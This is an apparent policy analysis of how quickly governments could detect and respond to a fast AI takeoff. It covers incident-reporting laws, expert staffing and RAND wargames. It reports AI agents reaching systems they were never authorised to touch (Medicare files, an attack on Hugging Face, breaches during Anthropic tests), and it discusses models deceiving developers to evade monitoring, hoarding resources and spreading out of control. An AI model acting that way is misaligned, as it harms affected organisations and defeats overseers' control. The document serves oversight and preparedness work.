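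Officials can spend the extra days on any stage, including choosing, so Amdahl's law doesn't limit this gain. But earlier signs are usually weaker, so they may take longer to assess and lead to more false alarms. Some dangers may give no early sign. Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that accumulates resources for some time before it does any visible harm.

Containment measures can also extend the window for responding. Gruetzemacher considers measures that delay an irrecoverable loss of control without stopping the AI system's attempts to gain power. Such a measure could give officials more time to choose a lasting one, if they can agree on the temporary one quickly.

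### How far AI advances during the delay

Delay also matters because the AI may keep improving while officials work. If capabilities double at a steady rate, a delay multiplies them by

2^(delay/doubling time)

| Doubling time | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 120 days | 1.06 times | 1.19 times |
| 15 days | 1.59 times | 4 times |

The slower rate resembles recent progress in the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a recent doubling time of about four months. The 15-day rate is hypothetical and eight times as fast.

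At the slower rate, officials act on a system much like the one the specialists assessed, but at the faster rate the assessment could be badly out of date before a 30-day response takes effect. A system that can complete tasks four times as long isn't necessarily four times as dangerous, though, and a small improvement could matter a great deal if it let the system escape.

In a fast takeoff, the doubling time may also shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 15 days and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. After 30 days, capabilities would be about six times their starting level. The AI Futures Project's older model, AI 2027, used about the same ratio, but for how much AI speeds up research rather than for AI capabilities in general.

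Forethought's figures suggest a slower start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI systems contribute as much research effort as people do, the AI systems' effort would grow at least 25-fold a year. That is a doubling about every 79 days, or growth of about 30% over a 30-day response. The estimate assumes that current trends in computing power and efficiency last until AI matches human research effort. Forethought says this is probably an underestimate, because it counts only growth in the number of AI researchers, not any increase in their ability beyond human level.

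### How long the window might be

Forecasts usually concern the length of the takeoff, not the length of the window. The AI Futures Project uses a model to estimate the time from an *automated coder*, which can do all of an AI company's programming, to *superintelligence*, which is much better than the best people at virtually every mental task. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gets a 26% chance from the model that this will take less than a year and a 43% chance that it will take less than three. His own estimates are 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

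Takeoff speed in the model depends heavily on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. A very fast takeoff usually requires AI's research taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With the middle values for each input, it improves too slowly, and if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. The results range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until companies have more computing power.

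The forecasters say that only some of the inputs to the model behind these numbers come from data, and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the dates. He said in December 2025 that he expected little new evidence about speed over the following year.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the model has 33 inputs, one of which could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This objection mainly concerns when a takeoff would begin. It is no reason to dismiss the danger, since METR's own model has only eight inputs and still predicts extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s. But such models can't be relied on to predict whether a government will have 9 days or 30.

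Estimating the window for action from the length of a takeoff requires another guess. Suppose that the danger becomes clear only when a tenth of the takeoff remains, and that people can no longer change the outcome once it ends. A one-year takeoff then leaves about 36 days, long enough for either government in the example. A six-month takeoff leaves about 18 days, so only the prepared government acts in time. A three-month takeoff leaves about 9 days, so only the prepared government could act in time, and only by rushing its decision.

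The length of the window need not depend on the speed of the takeoff. A single system might escape within days during an otherwise slow takeoff. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it most likely that loss of control will emerge gradually, as AI gains influence over social and economic life and over people's decisions. In that case the window could last for years, and saving 20 days would hardly matter. Officials would instead struggle to recognise when to act. The institute acknowledges that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could cause a loss of control, so its view is also a judgement.

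Uncertainty about the window's length affects whether waiting is a good policy. Suppose the window could last anywhere from one day to one year, and is as likely to last one to two days as two to four, and so on for each doubling. The unprepared government would be late about 58% of the time and the prepared one about 39%. In the earlier example of strict and light rules, raising the chance of being late from 20% to 39% cuts the value of waiting with preparation from 45 to 26, which is still more than the 20 for adopting strict rules now.

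If the longest possible window is 60 days instead of a year, the prepared government is late about 56% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 9, and the government should adopt strict rules at once. Even if officials could choose in 2 days instead of 5, waiting would be worth only about 17.

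## Do reporting duties and information channels give earlier warning?

A reporting duty gives a government earlier warning only if the developer notices that something went wrong and the event meets the legal definition of an incident. Neither could be safely assumed in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, and a reporting deadline could not have shortened that part of the delay.

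### The laws and their deadlines

Three American states and the European Union have created reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

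The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets deadlines in days for these reports. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The Illinois column follows the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed.

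| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breach |
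| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit |
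| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the recipient can do | Review it and pass it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government | Review it and pass it to other government bodies | Much the same as in California | Ask for documents and test the model; the Commission can require its withdrawal |

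The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model has to report, but only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for not reporting. A well-funded newcomer with few customers could therefore fail to report without risking a fine.

The fines are also small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for violations after the first. Even for a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that reports promptly is probably less worried about the fine than about its reputation, or about what officials will do if they find out some other way.

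### What counts as an incident

The three states use nearly the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. The laws define this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of AI behaviour or assistance with weapons.
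- The developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Most of these events are disasters that have already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a theft without waiting for confirmed harm. The European code, by contrast with this definition, treats the loss of weights as a cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

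Of the four kinds of incident, only deception of the developer can count before anyone is harmed, and it is the most useful for early warning. It also requires the most judgement. The developer, which may be about to release the model, has to decide whether the model's behaviour was deceptive, whether the test was designed to provoke that behaviour, and whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

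The Medicare case probably falls outside all four categories. Opening people's health records is a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't injure anyone physically, and damage of $1 billion seems unlikely. It would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the required way. An AI agent's attack on another company's computers may not count either. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is on the list of behaviours that can make a risk catastrophic, but only if the risk is of harm on that scale.

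The European definition is broader, since it includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, and the code mentions cyberattacks. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. It is less clear whether they cover a model that the developer has so far used only in-house, where the first signs of a fast takeoff would probably appear.

### When the clock starts, and who gets the report

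California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. A company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished investigating, which might take weeks. New York's rule, codified in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), leaves less room for this because its 72 hours can also begin when the developer learns facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred. But the section joins the two starting points with "or", so a company might still claim the later one. The engrossed Illinois text includes only the reasonable-belief starting point.

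All these reporting deadlines depend on what the company knows, so they give it little reason to look harder for incidents. A developer that barely monitors its agents will discover fewer incidents and have fewer reports to file. The state laws partly make up for this by requiring large developers to publish a plan for identifying and responding to incidents, and by fining those that don't follow their own plan. But each developer writes its own plan and could write a weak one that is easy to follow.

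The shortest deadline applies when death or serious injury is imminent. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an "appropriate" authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The laws don't require this to be the office that handles other AI incidents, so a developer facing a loss of control could comply by calling the local police, who would need to find out whom to call next.

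No state sets a deadline for passing a report on, and none requires its officials to tell the federal government. The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and in California and New York it also has to disclose whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. The European code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report afterwards. That is better for investigators, though four weeks could be longer than the whole intervention window.

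The states would accept a federal reporting system in place of their own if it were at least as strict. New York would still want to receive a copy of each report at the same time as federal officials do. California doesn't ask for copies, so its emergency office might hear about an incident only from federal officials, or not at all.

### How much delay a deadline would have cut

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, so it did not know it had anything to report until four days after the public disclosure.

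For this incident and the Medicare one, we can work out when a report would have been due if the event had counted and each deadline had applied. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access sometime in August, so the table gives a range, from 1 to 31 August. The European row uses the limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| Deadline | Hugging Face: days from start of attack to report | Medicare: days from access to report |
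|---|---:|---:|
| California, 15 days | 24 | 59 to 89 |
| EU, 5 days | 14 | 49 to 79 |
| New York or Illinois, 72 hours | 12 | 47 to 77 |
| Immediate report once the developer knows | 9 | 44 to 74 |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government 10 to 40 days after learning of the access. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay by 7 to 37 days. California's deadline would have shortened it by at most 25 days, and not at all if OpenAI had learned of the access in the last days of August. The remaining 44 to 74 days of the total delay passed before OpenAI knew of the access.

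These deadlines apply to reports to a US state office or the European Commission, so Australia would still have depended on the company or another government to pass on the warning.

The Hugging Face case better supports shorter reporting deadlines. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its agents, and California's rule would then have given it another 15 to report. Replacing that rule with New York's would have saved 12 days, more than OpenAI would have saved under California's rule by recognising its agents on the first day.

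In the earlier example, the prepared government needed one day for detection and reporting and nine days for everything else. With the Hugging Face delay and a 72-hour deadline, its response would take 21 days instead of 10. Under California's deadline, it would take 33 days, longer than the unprepared government's 30. A developer might report before the deadline in an obvious emergency. But a government that counts on a one-day warning needs much faster detection than OpenAI managed in July and a shorter deadline than any in the table.

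Anthropic's incidents also came to light late. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Even if the earliest breach happened on 30 April, the public learned of it 91 days later. Nobody can say how much a reporting deadline would have shortened this delay without knowing when Anthropic noticed the breaches. The company might also have told the three organisations before it told the public. It disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, according to Reuters.

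These few cases came to light because a victim complained publicly or a developer searched its own records, so we can learn little from them about incidents that nobody has found. But they suggest that a developer can go weeks without knowing what its agents have done. If so, the fastest way to improve reporting may be to make companies keep better logs and check them.

Reports from victims could also give earlier warning. Anyone can report an incident to the state offices, but officials are required to review only the reports that come from developers. The form also requires an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which Hugging Face would have struggled to give on 16 July because it didn't know whose model was involved. If an office read victims' reports too, it could ask every frontier developer the same day whether the attack matched anything in its logs.

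New York and Illinois have created part of what such an office would need. Large developers there will have to file the names and contact details of three people who answer government inquiries. Neither state requires these people to be available at night or on weekends.

### Regular reports and the rule that Washington dropped

Governments receive some information even when no incident has occurred. In all three states, large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default. The requirement covers in-house models that laws about public release don't cover, including the kind of research system in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues.

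Three months between summaries is reasonable while AI improves at its recent pace. If capabilities double every 120 days, they grow by about 70% in that time. In the hypothetical takeoff where they double every 15 days, they would grow 64-fold, and the officials' latest summary would describe a far weaker system than the current one. The laws let developers propose another schedule. In New York the office has to agree to it, but California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule. None of the three laws automatically shortens the interval when progress speeds up.

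The federal government nearly had a similar system. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and the physical and digital measures protecting their weights. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly handles export controls, would have collected the reports. Winter and Bullock report that the main opposition came from conservatives who objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

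Regular reports under this rule would probably not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face any sooner, because they weren't designed to warn of incidents as they happen. But they would have told federal officials in advance how a developer tested its agents and secured its systems. Officials could then have assessed the July attack faster, and would have known whom to call at the company.

Winter and Bullock think this kind of reporting should be federal because states generally lack the means to handle detailed technical secrets safely and can't do much with them. They are probably right about the most sensitive material. But the federal rule is gone and the state laws exist, so for now a warning is likely to reach an American government through California, and from January through New York or Illinois.

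### Testers, auditors and evaluators inside the company

Governments can also look for danger themselves. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Winter and Bullock describe the two sharing results and sometimes testing a model together. SB 53 doesn't hinder such testing, because giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it and so doesn't trigger the law's requirement to publish a report on the model.

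Testing of this kind can reveal a dangerous ability before any incident occurs, which would leave more time to respond instead of only making the response faster. But a test before release comes late if the developer has already been using the model internally for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. To catch that sort of problem, government testers would need access when a company first starts using a model, and again after major changes.

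Auditors check the company more than the model. The engrossed Illinois bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it would also send to the state. Morrison Foerster calls Illinois the first state to require such audits. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, also proposed outside verification.

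A yearly audit can find weak monitoring before a fast takeoff, though it is too slow to raise the alarm during one. The Illinois auditor would assess the company's internal controls and whether it complies with its published safety plan, including the part on identifying incidents. If an auditor had looked at how long a developer took to notice its agents reaching outside systems, the company could have fixed its monitoring before it mattered. The audit will achieve less if the auditor only confirms that the plan exists and that staff have followed it.

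Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company all year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Either company could withdraw or narrow its promise. Wasil and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, but with inspectors who work for the government.

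Evaluators could save time by noticing a problem that the company's staff had missed or explained away, and by telling officials before the company's lawyers had settled whether it had to be reported. The second gain depends on the terms of their access. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak to officials might still find problems, but wouldn't give the government a separate source of information. One who can call a government office directly would be a much stronger safeguard, though companies might show that person less.

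OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. METR published its investigation on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. That is fast for a careful investigation, and it gave the public an account that didn't come from the company alone. But it was still too slow to warn anyone, which is the main argument for having evaluators inside the company before an incident.

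### Employees who raise the alarm

Employees may know about a danger long before any of these outsiders. Even if they know whom to contact in the government, they may fear losing their jobs.

SB 53 gives valuable protections to employees deciding whether to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If a court finds that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can also block retaliation while a case continues.

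The law's whistleblower protections cover very few people. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who runs the data centre probably doesn't, even if they notice agents using machines they shouldn't. California's general whistleblower law protects employees outside the safety team, including that engineer, when they report a suspected violation of law, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

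Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. They argue that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal but might have done great harm. An employee outside the safety team who reported a plan to do so would have had little protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress, would close most of this gap. It would forbid retaliation against people who tell an appropriate government agency about substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Winter and Bullock compare this to the protection railway workers already have when they report hazardous conditions. The bill was still a proposal when they recommended it in April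 2026. The European Union has the same gap. Since August 2026 it has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers that break no law.

Who receives a disclosure also matters. California's protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, although that office receives the developers' own reports. A safety researcher who wants full protection has to go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, whose staff would then have to bring in the emergency office. The Illinois text includes the state's emergency management agency as a recipient. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

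Large developers in California also have to offer staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update, and the company's directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter. This timetable suits complaints about safety culture, but in a three-week emergency the danger could be over, or out of control, before the first update.

Unlike every deadline in the table, whistleblower protection doesn't depend on the company admitting that there has been an incident, so it may be the only channel that works when managers want to hide a problem. It doesn't help when nobody in the company has noticed the problem, as seems to have been the case with the Medicare files until August.

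### Too many reports and too many secrets

Widening a definition that is too narrow could leave officials with more reports than they can read. Companies would add to the number by reporting anything doubtful, since filing an unnecessary report is little trouble and they could be fined for failing to file a required one.

An invented example shows where this becomes a problem. Suppose four serious incidents happen in a year and a specialist needs half a day to review each report. A narrow definition might produce 10 reports and catch two of the four incidents. If a wider definition produced 200 reports and caught all four, reviewing them would take 100 working days, less than half of one specialist's year. If developers had to report every unexpected action by an agent, they might file 20,000 reports, enough to occupy about 45 specialists for the year. Only one report in 5,000 would describe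 a serious incident, and tired reviewers could easily miss it.

The first and last definitions are far apart, and a state could choose a rule between them. It could require a report whenever an AI agent enters another organisation's computers without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Medicare files, and the four that Anthropic disclosed. Six reports in a year would be manageable, and so would ten times as many. The state could also require companies to report the theft of a frontier model's weights on the same terms. Neither rule would require a company to judge how catastrophic the danger was before reporting it.

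A shorter deadline creates a different problem, because early reports contain less information and more mistakes. Developers may hesitate to send one if they fear being held responsible for its mistakes. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should reassure a company reporting on incomplete evidence. It would be sensible for developers to send a brief notice within hours and a fuller report within days. Current laws allow this, since developers can amend their reports, but don't require the fuller report.

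Officials also have to keep secret what they learn. A report might describe an unrepaired flaw in a developer's security or a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and an attacker could use either. The three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California also restricts reports about internal use to people with a specific need to know.

The drawback is that outsiders can't see whether the system works, because they will have to rely on yearly anonymized summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's is planned for 2029. If the number of incidents in a summary seems implausibly low, readers won't be able to tell whether developers had few incidents, noticed few or decided that few qualified.

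Secrecy can also delay warnings inside government. Before passing on a report, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York's officials may consider these risks but don't have to, and the law also lists the incident's severity and whether the danger continues as factors to consider. New York's version is better suited to an emergency, when a cautious official could spend days consulting lawyers about a report that another agency needs at once. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies can't set up secure sharing at short notice and need a system already in regular use. Otherwise, officials with the first warning would have to find out that day who in Washington is allowed to read it and how to send it to them.

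## What can trained staff and rehearsals speed up?

When a warning reaches a government, someone has to work out whether it is true and how bad it could get. Trained staff mainly speed up this assessment. They may also speed up the decision that follows, if they can give officials a few worked-out options. Rehearsals could make both faster, though there is little direct evidence that they do.

### What specialists do in the first days

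Suppose an employee reports that one of their company's AI agents has been copying files to outside computers. Specialists would ask for the agent's full logs, because the result of its work may look normal. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, gives the example that an agent can book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake along the way, which only a record of every step would reveal. He told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so specialists have to rely on their own judgement.

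They also have to ask the developer how many copies of the agent are running and where, which passwords and accounts it can use, whether the company can stop it without destroying the evidence, and whether customers are running the same model. An official without technical training might ask whether the agent is under control and accept a reassuring answer.

Finally, specialists draft options. They might propose cutting off the agent's internet access, suspending every agent built on the same model or shutting down a whole data centre. For each option, officials need to know how long it takes, what else it would break and whether they can reverse it. In the earlier six-stage example, the prepared government took 10 days to respond, including 5 to choose an option. If good drafts shortened the choice by 2 days, the response would take 8.

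### The offices that would do the work

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have an office with some of these specialists. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, it tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and studies whether hostile actors could use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons.

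CAISI's regular budget is $10 million, unchanged from the previous two years, according to FedScoop's July 2026 article *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the news site Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. Estimates of the UK AI Security Institute's funding range from almost six to roughly ten times CAISI's, partly because they count CAISI's money differently.

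| Office | Budget per year |
|---|---:|
| US centre, regular budget | $10 million |
| US centre, including the loan | $15 million |
| US centre, under a bill before Congress | $20 million |
| US centre, what the bill's sponsor thinks it needs | about $100 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, implied by the comparisons | $80 million to $100 million |

The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, which matters in an emergency because people have to work in shifts. Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. Covering AI, computer security and biology this way would take at least 13 people, plus cover for illness and holidays, and they would have little time for other work.

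When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The office has the legal power to demand documents and test models, which the British and American offices lack, so they depend on developers to cooperate. But political pressure to represent all the member states' nationalities proportionally adds to the European office's hiring problems, according to Winter and Bullock.

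The American centre is small, but Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Even so, the centre had only a marginal role in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It seems to have tested the technology days before the models went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. This apparently made little difference to the decision, which mostly depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

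The British institute seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found, and none that the American centre found. This is decent evidence that the British staff are good at finding problems, but weaker evidence of how quickly a prime minister would act on their advice in an emergency.

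### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

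According to *Who is Jay Clayton?* in Financial Express, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator, not an AI researcher, and the force won't be a research laboratory.

It could still speed up convening, because its members lead agencies that would have to act and can reach the president directly. Other departments are starting to appoint contacts. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. For technical assessment, though, that group would probably need the Commerce Department's specialists or outside help.

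Two former officials said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the White House had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's centre to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the AI industry. Both could happen. In an emergency, a specialist who reports directly to the White House could save days, but might soften the warning if they are afraid of losing their job.

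### Borrowing experts from industry

Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the American government could call in during an emergency. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from places such as universities and state governments, and they also suggest changing it so that agencies could borrow AI experts from companies. They don't work out how a reserve would operate, and it would face at least three obstacles.

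A reserve partly avoids the problem of pay, since its members keep their normal jobs and the government pays only for training and call-outs. But their employers might refuse to release them. If AI agents were attacking companies across the country, AI developers would need their own security experts just when the government called them up.

Experts will need security clearances if officials have to show them secret intelligence, for example about whether a foreign government is involved. Background checks often take months, so an expert who applied on the first day of an emergency could still be waiting when it became too late to intervene. The government would have to clear experts in advance and keep their clearances current.

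Conflicts of interest are hardest to avoid because the people who best understand a frontier model often work for its developer or a competitor. An OpenAI employee who recommends halting an Anthropic model helps their employer, and one who recommends halting an OpenAI model may reduce the value of their shares. Suppose a reserve has 30 members, of whom 10 work for the model's developer and 12 for competitors. Excluding those 22 would leave 8 people, perhaps with less direct knowledge of the model. It would be better to let the 22 explain the technical evidence while civil servants write the recommendation.

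Even past employment can be a problem. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as director of the American centre after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company. If officials distrust experts because of where they have worked, they might not use a reserve in an emergency, even if it is ready.

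Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, favours "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. These give agencies more time to train people and deal with clearances, but with two-year tours, about half the staff would leave each year. The British government has relied more on recruitment, and under two prime ministers it has made hiring researchers from frontier developers a formal target for its institute.

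### A rehearsal with rogue AI agents

One of RAND's simulated meetings of senior national security officials deals with a loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players were 7 current or former senior government leaders, 10 current or former government staff and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience.

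The people playing these officials had no preparation, and each two-hour run included briefings from an expert. Their fictional staffs gave them possible courses of action, so they didn't have to start from nothing.

In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, after investigators have established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

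Every group got stuck on who was behind the attack. Players who suspected China wanted a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese military action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China to join an international coalition, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

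The players found some measures that made sense in all three cases, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are useful in a fast emergency because officials can start them before the specialists finish their assessment.

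Shutting systems down was harder than recommending it, because the players didn't know which systems were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or what it would do to the economy. Many of the robots might also have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would need. In two runs, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

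In the second half, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

Afterwards, the players asked for people who could quickly analyse an AI model and trace an attack to its source. They weren't sure whether the government should employ these people itself or rely on a partnership with AI developers. They also wanted a detailed response plan, backup systems for essential services and a way to communicate if the agents had compromised the telephone network. Expert staff could shorten the argument over who was responsible and help write the plan, but they couldn't install a shutdown switch or build backup power during the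 emergency.

### How much a two-hour exercise can tell us

Girven reports that RAND ran nine such scenarios a total of 52 times over the previous year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. The capabilities requested differ by scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and stronger counterintelligence among the proposed capabilities, whereas players in Robot Insurgency wanted to be able to trace cyberattacks and shut down machines. A government that rehearses only one kind of emergency may therefore hire the wrong specialists for the next one.

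We can't tell from the Robot Insurgency runs whether preparation would have made the players faster. The observers recorded which questions and missing capabilities held up the discussion, but not how long each decision took. No group had a prepared plan, so researchers couldn't compare planning with improvisation. A request for a plan doesn't show that the plan would work, because players who face a crisis without one will naturally ask for it.

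Smith and colleagues intend to give some later groups the ability to trace the attack quickly, and perhaps ready-made plans to criticise. These runs would be more informative if RAND also timed the decisions and had experts judge their quality, since a fast decision doesn't help if it's wrong.

Another reason for caution is that players may decide more boldly than real officials would, because they know that nobody will die if they are wrong and that the session ends after two hours. The designers also chose the danger and when the players would learn the truth, whereas in a real emergency investigators might still be arguing about who was responsible after a week.

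These groups also didn't practise working with an AI company, since the players were officials and analysts. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers have clear protocols for escalating reports of danger and rehearse them regularly. A joint rehearsal could reveal simple problems, such as a company contact who doesn't answer at night or an engineer who isn't allowed to share the logs. Fixing these could save more time than another discussion among senior officials.

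### What fire commanders can teach officials

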